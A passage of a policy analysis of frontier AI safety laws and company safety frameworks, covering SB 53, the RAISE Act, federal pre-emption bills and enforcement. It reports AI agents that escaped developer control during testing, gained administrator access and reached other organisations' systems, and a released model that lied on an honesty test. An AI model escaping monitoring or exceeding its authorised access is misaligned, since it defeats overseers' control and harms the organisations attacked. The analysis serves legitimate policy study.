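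The calculation also leaves out some gains. A month's lead may win customers who stay for years, and it can speed up the company's work on its next model. If those gains are large, even the EU's maximum penalty could look affordable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it develops its models and by letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe development and testing were a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

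Neither is a claim under SB 53. Press accounts of the complaint also don't mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or its statutory framework as a basis for the state's case. The unfair competition claim could in principle rest partly on a breach of SB 53, as described above, but the reported allegations concern misleading assurances, poor monitoring and unauthorised access. The state says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

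The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure OpenAI itself gave to Bonta's office. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Nobody has separately confirmed that each case was a cyberattack. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. If the figure is right, California's routine reporting rules, the press and an outside investigation together failed to reveal many of the cases, and the number emerged only through a formal inquiry.

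OpenAI told the Associated Press in response that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed similar incidents, but that would be a better argument for suing them too than for leaving OpenAI alone. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

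#### Why not use SB 53?

Bonta's office has not publicly explained the choice, but several reasons are apparent. Under SB 53, the state would have had to connect OpenAI's conduct to a specific promise in its framework, and the framework OpenAI had published under the act in May was vague about safeguards. SB 53 also bans false statements only if they are about catastrophic risk or the framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety in general.

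The older law also offers stronger remedies. The state is asking for injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Surrender of profits would change the earlier calculation, because if Larkfield had to hand over the $100 million it made by releasing early, it would gain nothing from the breach, however small the fine. Proving which profits came from the misconduct is difficult, especially when it happened in testing and not in a product on sale.

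The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, one four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations of the Unfair Competition Law in other ways, such as by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Matching Larkfield's $100 million gain would take 40,000 violations at $2,500 each, which a company with millions of users could plausibly reach if each misleading message to a user counted.

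The suit also differs from framework enforcement because it relies on public nuisance law, which OpenAI can't rewrite the way it can its own framework. If the state wins, a judge will decide what adequate monitoring and containment require, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. That would create something like the legal minimum that New York's legislature removed from the RAISE Act, at least for one company. But the ruling would come after the attack, and other developers would have to guess how far it applied to them.

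### Other enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine, settlement or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public. The nearest thing to one is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint.

Other states have acted without a law like SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August over the July attack. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general had written to the company earlier that month, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The demand to stop testing was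 more direct than anything in the state laws on frameworks, though a letter alone is not legally binding.

The first official figures under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on reports from covered employees. Both will publish only anonymised, combined information. If the incident report is empty, readers won't be able to tell whether no incidents met the definition or companies failed to report them.

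## Do binding frameworks become weaker or out of date?

Developers probably promise less about safeguards and halting once their promises are enforceable, as critics of codification claim, though the evidence comes mainly from two companies. They don't reduce the range of risks that their frameworks cover. Critics also complain that law keeps weak rules in place while the technology advances. This is true of the definitions written by legislators, and the most important one, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, is already out of date. It isn't true of developers' thresholds, which developers can edit whenever they like under the state laws.

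### Why an enforceable promise might be a smaller promise

The argument that law makes developers promise less has three premises:

1. The law enforces whatever the developer wrote.
2. Critics and officials can prove a breach of a precise promise more easily than a breach of a vague one.
3. Nothing in the law stops the developer from writing a vaguer promise.

The first premise is true in the American states. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to comply with a framework that it writes itself, on topics the state chose. The premise is only partly true in the EU, where companies must keep their methods state of the art whatever their frameworks say.

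*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article by Gallagher, describes two cases that support the second premise. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that committed it not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but because the limit was a number, anyone could compare it with the model's result.

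Google's framework is less precise. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones. Most people would call the increase in score material, but a critic would have to argue about what "material" means, and Google could answer that a puzzle score is little evidence of danger. Imprecision also made the dispute over OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.3-Codex hard to settle.

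Precision can also protect a company. If Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, promises thirty days of outside testing and completes them, it can prove that it complied. If it promises "appropriate" testing, a judge may decide after a disaster, with hindsight, what was appropriate. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a precise promise that is easy to keep. The argument thus gives more reason to expect less demanding frameworks than to expect vaguer ones.

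A small fine can discourage companies from making expensive promises even if it is too small to make them keep those promises, because a company can easily delete a promise before anyone has relied on it. This answers a second objection, that California's fines are too small to change a release date.

The third premise is correct for California, which only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. From 2027, New York's requirement to do so "in detail" may give developers less freedom in what they write.

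### What the frameworks show

The best baseline is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks published before SB 53 took effect. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

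Those scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave, and different criteria would change them. But they are some evidence against the simple explanation that law made good frameworks worse. Nearly all the companies lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and capability thresholds for pausing development. A lawyer worried about enforcement would remove exactly these commitments, but most companies had never made them.

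The trend towards looser wording also began before the law. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Competition and models getting closer to the thresholds can explain such changes, even if lawyers had no part in them.

Comparing two documents from the same company is more informative, because both come from the same managers facing the same rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a statutory framework separate from their voluntary one, and in both cases the voluntary framework contains the firmest promises to halt or delay. Gallagher calls Anthropic's statutory framework "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework's requirements are so easy to meet.

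In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also put their most specific new rules outside their legal documents. OpenAI announced its 30-minute limit for checking alarms about Astra in a post about security, and Anthropic put its "five times their cost" test for automated research in its voluntary policy. Both companies can write precise rules, but they chose to leave these out of the documents that the Attorney General could most easily enforce.

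In their legal documents, companies covered the risks that the law named, such as nuclear weapons or manipulation, even if they had dropped those risks from their voluntary documents. They promised less where the law let them decide what to include.

The evidence is still thin. It covers two companies in one year, and Anthropic's two documents may differ partly because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently from the company's own policy. A stronger test would score each company's voluntary and statutory documents on the same 65 criteria. If the statutory documents scored lower on safeguards at most companies, it would be hard to explain the gap by anything other than their legal status.

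### Why companies avoid declaring a threshold reached

A company can also leave a demanding promise in place but avoid admitting that it applies. Anthropic gave this as a reason for abandoning its old policy. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

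Suppose Larkfield's tests leave it about equally likely that a new model has or hasn't reached the threshold. If Larkfield declares the threshold reached, it must do the thirty days of outside testing and lose the $100 million that an earlier release would bring. If it declares the threshold not reached, the Attorney General would have to discover the borderline evidence and prove that the model had the ability. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected fine for a single violation in California is at most $50,000. Larkfield's managers could respond to a difference that large without lying, by asking for one more test when a result suggests the model has reached the threshold and stopping when a result suggests it hasn't.

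Codification could make this worse, because a company that declares a threshold reached now has a legal duty to apply the safeguards. What the state must prove depends largely on how the company words its promise. If Larkfield writes "if a model can break into hospital networks", the state can try to prove that the model could. But if the promise reads "if we determine that a model can", the state must show that Larkfield made that determination, or that it promised a fair process and didn't follow it. California's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements also protects a company that honestly announces the wrong result.

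OpenAI's ratings of GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra are evidence on the other side, since it was unsure about both models and gave each the higher rating. That default helps, because more uncertainty then leads to more safeguards. But OpenAI also interpreted narrowly what those ratings required, and a company that can reinterpret a threshold's requirements has less reason to deny reaching it.

Anthropic replaced most of the automatic halts at its thresholds with reports and public goals, so that reaching a threshold would have less serious consequences for the company. That probably makes the company more candid, but candour is less useful if it leads to little action. Williams and Freund point out that keeping the commitment to pause and relying on the escape clause would have created another bad incentive, to argue that a release added little to overall risk even when it added a lot.

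Judging whether a threshold has been met remains difficult, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a doubling in the rate of AI progress meets the threshold if automation is a plausible cause. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Based on the investigation and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

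By Zvi's account, estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5x in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7x in another, then to about 1.9x once unreleased models were included. The uncertainty is wide enough that reasonable people can disagree about whether 1.9x counts as a doubling. But Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because its remaining promises to delay depend on it.

### Lessons from company privacy policies

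The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced companies' own privacy promises since the late 1990s. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the FTC used its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices, treating a broken privacy policy as deception of customers. Companies that promised nothing were much safer, which is the incentive that critics of SB 53 describe. California went further with a law, much like SB 53 in design, that took effect in July 2004 and required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it.

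#### Gateway Learning

The FTC's most relevant case concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. The FTC (2004) alleged in *Gateway Learning Settles FTC Privacy Charges* that the company began renting out that information in April 2003, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. In June it revised the policy to allow this and kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise.

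The FTC alleged that Gateway broke its original promise by renting out the data before the revision, that it unfairly applied the new policy to data collected earlier, and that it failed to notify customers of the change, though it had said it would. Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It agreed not to apply material changes to old data unless customers actively consented, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

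The settlement let Gateway write a weaker policy for new customers, but it had to honour the old promise to people who had given it their data while that promise was in force. A similar rule for AI would let Larkfield raise its hacking threshold for future models, but not for a model that had already crossed the old threshold. California's SB 53 has no such rule. The Attorney General could perhaps try the FTC's reasoning under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, but that would be a new use of the law.

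#### Did privacy policies become worse?

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million privacy policies from two decades of archived pages, covering over 130,000 websites. The policies doubled in length, and their reading level rose by a full school grade. They also consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. The study can't show that enforcement caused the policies to change, because websites were also collecting far more data by the end of the period.

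The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, provides a better test because it specifies much of what a privacy policy must contain. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared versions of 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the law. The later versions were considerably longer, covered more of the practices the law addresses, and were more specific on average. But in many policies, wider coverage came with less specific wording.

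So the record suggests that companies add whatever the law clearly asks for, sometimes with little detail, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with manipulation and nuclear risks. It doesn't support a general rule that enforceable documents become vague, but it does support Brookings's worry that reports under SB 53 could become increasingly boilerplate.

#### Where the comparison fails

Gateway's customers had each given the company something, relying on its promise, and each could accept or refuse a change to it. A safety framework protects people who may never have heard of the developer. They can't consent to a weaker threshold, and they can't avoid a pandemic or a cyberattack by switching to another company.

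Companies also have much better reasons to hedge in a safety framework than in a privacy policy. A privacy policy mostly describes what a company does with data now, which the company can look up, while a safety framework describes what the company will do if a future model has an ability that nobody can measure well.

However, developers may find it harder to hide a change to a safety framework than Gateway did with its privacy policy. Almost nobody reads privacy policies, and there are far too many for regulators to follow. Only a handful of companies publish safety frameworks, and groups such as METR and the Midas Project compare the versions closely.

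### Do the laws freeze weak thresholds?

The state laws still let developers raise or lower their thresholds. If a better test for hacking ability appears in March, Larkfield can adopt it that month.

The law may still discourage improvements. Larkfield must publish a justification whether it raises or lowers its safety standards, but raising them also gives it more to comply with. A manager who wants to add a promise must persuade the company's lawyers to accept another way the company could break the law, and can avoid that argument by putting the promise in the voluntary policy instead. A weak statutory threshold could therefore last for years because the company has little reason to strengthen it, even though the law would allow it to.

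A developer can't edit the terms in the statute itself, such as the list of catastrophic risks, the harm thresholds, and the definition of covered models.

### How the 10^26 definition aged

The California Legislature's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computing used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. If it builds a new model on an old one, it must also count the computing used for the old one.

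Legislators used computing power to define frontier models because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, to take a hypothetical rate, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 could be matched in 2026 with about 7 × 10^25. The newer model would be just as dangerous, but it would not count as a frontier model.

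Something like this has now happened. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said many used far fewer, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

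Brookings had reported a different worry, that companies would deliberately stay just below the threshold to avoid regulation. It also wrote that 10^26 was several orders of magnitude beyond current models, which was wrong, since outside estimates in October 2025 already put a few models above it. The threshold was close to the frontier when the law passed, and ordinary efficiency gains then let developers build capable models below it without needing to evade regulation.

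#### Which duties lapse?

Suppose Larkfield, a developer with revenue well above $500 million, trains a very capable model using 6 × 10^25 operations. Its duties under SB 53 depend on whether it has ever trained a larger one.

| Duty in California | Larkfield has also trained a model above 10^26 | Larkfield never has |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes, but the framework need not cover this model | No |
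| Publish risk assessments when it releases this model | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using this model internally | No | No |
| Report a serious incident involving this model | No | No |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Only about its framework and its larger models | No |

Once a company has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, the act has no obvious way for it to stop being a frontier developer. Since Anthropic's statement was about "most" of its models, the company probably still must have a framework. But the law may not require that framework to apply to most of the models people use. A newer company with efficient methods might never be covered.

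A developer can choose to apply its statutory framework to smaller models, and would then have to keep that promise. Many developers probably won't do this, given the incentive to promise less. OpenAI's legal document already covers only models that meet the legal compute thresholds.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, another Chinese report, says McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. He may be right, since an incident counts under SB 53 only if it involves a frontier model. But when the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, it could have meant the amount of harm. Outsiders can't check his explanation without OpenAI's training figures.

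#### Would a lower number help?

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, which the EU already uses. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. Its argument deserves some extra weight because it goes against the company's own commercial interest.

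EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He said it was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes that comparison much less persuasive, at least for Claude. His concern about small companies has some merit as an objection to a federal law without a revenue threshold, but less as an objection to changing SB 53, which doesn't require smaller companies to have a framework.

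The lower number would age too. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold reduction would buy about two years.

### What could keep the rules current?

Lawmakers expected some of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, advised them to create ways to update thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the metric behind them. SB 53 only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the definitions. Members can introduce bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

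A July draft of the act would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by issuing a rule (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), which could have allowed a response within months to news like Anthropic's. The objection is that an official could also widen the law's reach without a vote, and that companies need to know whether the law will apply before they start an expensive training run. The final act leaves the decision to the legislature. New York's new office can make rules to implement that state's act, but a rule that replaced a number in the statute would probably be challenged in court.

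Shared technical standards could lead developers to update their frameworks without any new law. A California developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". As those standards improve, an unchanged framework becomes harder to defend. But the law requires the developer only to describe its approach to the standards, and the industry consensus comes largely from the companies that the law is meant to restrain.

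Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify*, by researchers at GovAI, Carnegie and elsewhere, similarly warns that governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies. SB 53's 10^26 definition went out of date in the law's first year. This supports Ball's view about technical numbers in statutes, but it doesn't show that companies will keep their own numbers current. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies subject to them shouldn't either.

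That leaves public comparison, which requires no official to act. Because California makes developers publish their frameworks, anyone can compare them and ask why one company has a safeguard that another lacks. The highest score was 35%, but companies could have reached 52% by copying one another, which suggests that comparison could improve frameworks a fair amount. It works best when promises are specific, but a developer that fears comparison can write less, just as one that fears enforcement can.

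## Can the laws themselves be loosened under the same pressure?

Laws can be loosened too, but so far this has happened mostly before they took effect. California, New York and Colorado all ended up with weaker AI laws than their legislatures first passed, and each state made the change before the original rules applied to anyone. No legislature appears to have loosened a frontier safety law already in force, though Congress could override all three state laws at once.

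### Retreats before the first deadline

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down. Earlier that month, lawmakers had softened the bill at Anthropic's suggestion by removing the Attorney General's power to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a disaster occurred.

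Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and doesn't ban risky releases or impose shutdown or audit requirements. His objection applies at least as well to SB 53, since SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the computing threshold starting in 2027.

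The maximum fines fell too. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Governor Hochul and the New York legislature similarly replaced the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky deployment with California's disclosure rules.

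Colorado's AI law concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, but it shows how quickly a state can weaken a law under pressure. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 30 June, but Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the legal challenge is probably not the whole explanation.

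This timing is similar to when the companies edited their own frameworks. An industry has the most to gain from changing a law just before companies must comply, because repeal saves them less once they have written the documents and hired the staff.

Lawmakers in California and New York both dropped a legal minimum and kept duties to publish. SB 53 may have survived its first year partly because it requires little, since a company that can edit its own threshold has no need to lobby for a weaker law.

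The EU has held firmer on general-purpose models. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and the obligations for general-purpose models began that August. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2026.

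Some parts of the EU's rules are easier to change, however. The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Raising it would exempt some models from the systemic-risk duties. The AI Office can also arrange a revision of the Code of Practice.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom proposing a way to avoid duplicate rules. The company asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

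The word "signed" matters because a company can withdraw from the Code at any time, and its agreements with the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are voluntary. California would have accepted a promise that the company could take back in place of a binding duty. Requiring the company to keep following the Code would have been much better, and in some ways stricter than SB 53, although Californians might have seen only a summary of the framework.

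Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their US competitors had to. This is the reasoning behind a competitor clause, applied to a state instead of a company. California accepted only a small part of the proposal. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if the federal rules are about as strict.

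A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major developer to call for changes to SB 53, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted models to be monitored during training, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. These would be improvements, but neither would affect how a developer sets or changes its thresholds.

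OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 would tighten the rules in some ways and loosen them in others. Under what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then override the states. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments.

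### Pressure from Washington

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to a memo seen by CBS News (*DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*), the task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise illegal.

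None of this changes what SB 53 requires. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force does not displace any state law. It contrasts this with airline regulation, where Congress expressly barred states from setting their own rules. Federal law's power to override state law is called pre-emption.

The administration can still discourage states from passing new laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator in June and plans to reintroduce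 it.

Congress has been harder to persuade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with principles for legislation, including that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have produced the most serious bills. Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. They then moved its frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its pre-emption of state laws is narrower but has no end date. The bill was still in committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI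 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

#### The argument for one rulebook

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the case made by Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group. He argues that inconsistent state rules, such as conflicting rules on age verification, are especially expensive for small businesses and may drive some services out of certain states. The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because New York and Illinois largely copied California and the framework duties apply to a handful of very large companies.

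A better argument, which Bullock (2026) makes in *Congress Should Do Something*, is that federal agencies have far more capacity than states to write and enforce technical rules. Bullock describes xAI's framework as bare-bones and says California has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock still judged the June draft harmful overall, because it would also have blocked stricter laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029.

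#### The Congress of January 2027

The midterm elections made it less likely that a weak federal law will override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, would also reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards.

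With these majorities, Democrats could block a bill but not pass a strong one on their own. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Sponsors would also have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress leaves unfinished, because it lapses in January.

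### Is a law harder to loosen than a company policy?

| | Company framework | State law | Federal law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change | As little as a day | Just over nine months for the RAISE Act, from first passage to the final rewrite | No pre-emption statute after more than a year of attempts | Often a year or more |
| What outsiders see first | Often nothing | Bill text and votes, though leaders may settle the terms beforehand | Bill text, hearings and votes | The proposal and each institution's position |
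| Who must agree | The company's leadership and, at Anthropic, its board | Both chambers and the governor | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | The Commission to propose, then Parliament and most member states |
| Who can object in time to matter | Staff, directors and anyone the company consults | Legislators, other companies, campaigners and voters | The same, plus the states | The same, plus national governments |

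A law in force is clearly harder to loosen than a voluntary framework, because opponents of a change usually get a warning and several chances to stop it. The decision also rests with legislators instead of developers. A developer can lose customers within weeks of a rival's release, but a state legislator loses nothing directly, and a serious accident may make voters demand stricter rules. Fiefia's primary win suggests that even a Republican can survive politically after resisting the White House on AI.

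The procedure is less open than it appears in the table. Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on the main terms of the RAISE rewrite before the legislature voted on the new text. Companies can also hire lobbyists for every stage, while most of the people a law protects will never learn that a hearing took place.

Officials can also relax a law without amending it, by choosing not to enforce it. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can decide not to sue without anyone else's agreement and without publishing a reason. This is as quick as a company reinterpreting its own framework, and outsiders have even less to examine.

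Laws that are hard to amend are also hard to improve. Bullock warns that a federal law could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, because Congress has found such laws much harder to pass than states have. The federal executive can act quickly, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's use of export controls effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. But Bullock considers the legal basis for such decisions questionable, and a future official could reverse them just as quickly.

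Even if the current state laws stay unchanged, developers can still loosen their capability thresholds. Under SB 53, every developer could raise its thresholds annually for ten years and publish its reasons. Codification has moved negotiation over disclosure to the legislature, but in the United States negotiation over thresholds still happens mostly inside the companies.

### What would pre-emption leave in force?

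Whether the laws can be loosened depends on what Congress enacts. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep California's 30-day rule on justifying a material modification to a framework. It would improve on the rule by defining "material modification" to include a significant change in how the developer assesses or manages risk under the framework. That definition might cover a reinterpretation like OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex.

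The bill also goes further than any of the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, not just whether they followed their own frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

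One provision could only loosen the law. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider gains in efficiency, even though they are the best reason to lower the threshold.

The start dates create a more immediate problem. If Congress passed the bill as introduced and it became law on 1 March 2027, developers wouldn't need a federal framework until 1 March 2028, but the ban on state rules has no stated delay. Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, could take its framework off its website in March 2027 and raise its hacking threshold in June without publishing a reason. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar objection about the outside assessors, saying a market for them will take years to establish.

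| Duty on a large developer | California now | First year of the FRONTIER Act | After the first year | Pre-emption with no federal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Follow it | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Justify material changes | Within 30 days | No | Within 30 days | No |
| Meet a legal minimum | None | Emergency orders only | Minimum requirements for frameworks, outside assessment of the largest developers, emergency orders | None |

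The table is based on the assumption that the ban covers existing laws, which isn't certain. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that duties dating from January 2026 are not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so a court would have to choose between the bill's wording and its sponsors' apparent purpose.

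Whether the ban covers the duty to follow a framework is disputed for another reason. The ban applies to disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and following one's own safety rules is arguably none of these. If that duty survived but the duty to publish did not, the Attorney General would be enforcing a document that outsiders might never see. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, but employees would have fewer violations of the act to report.

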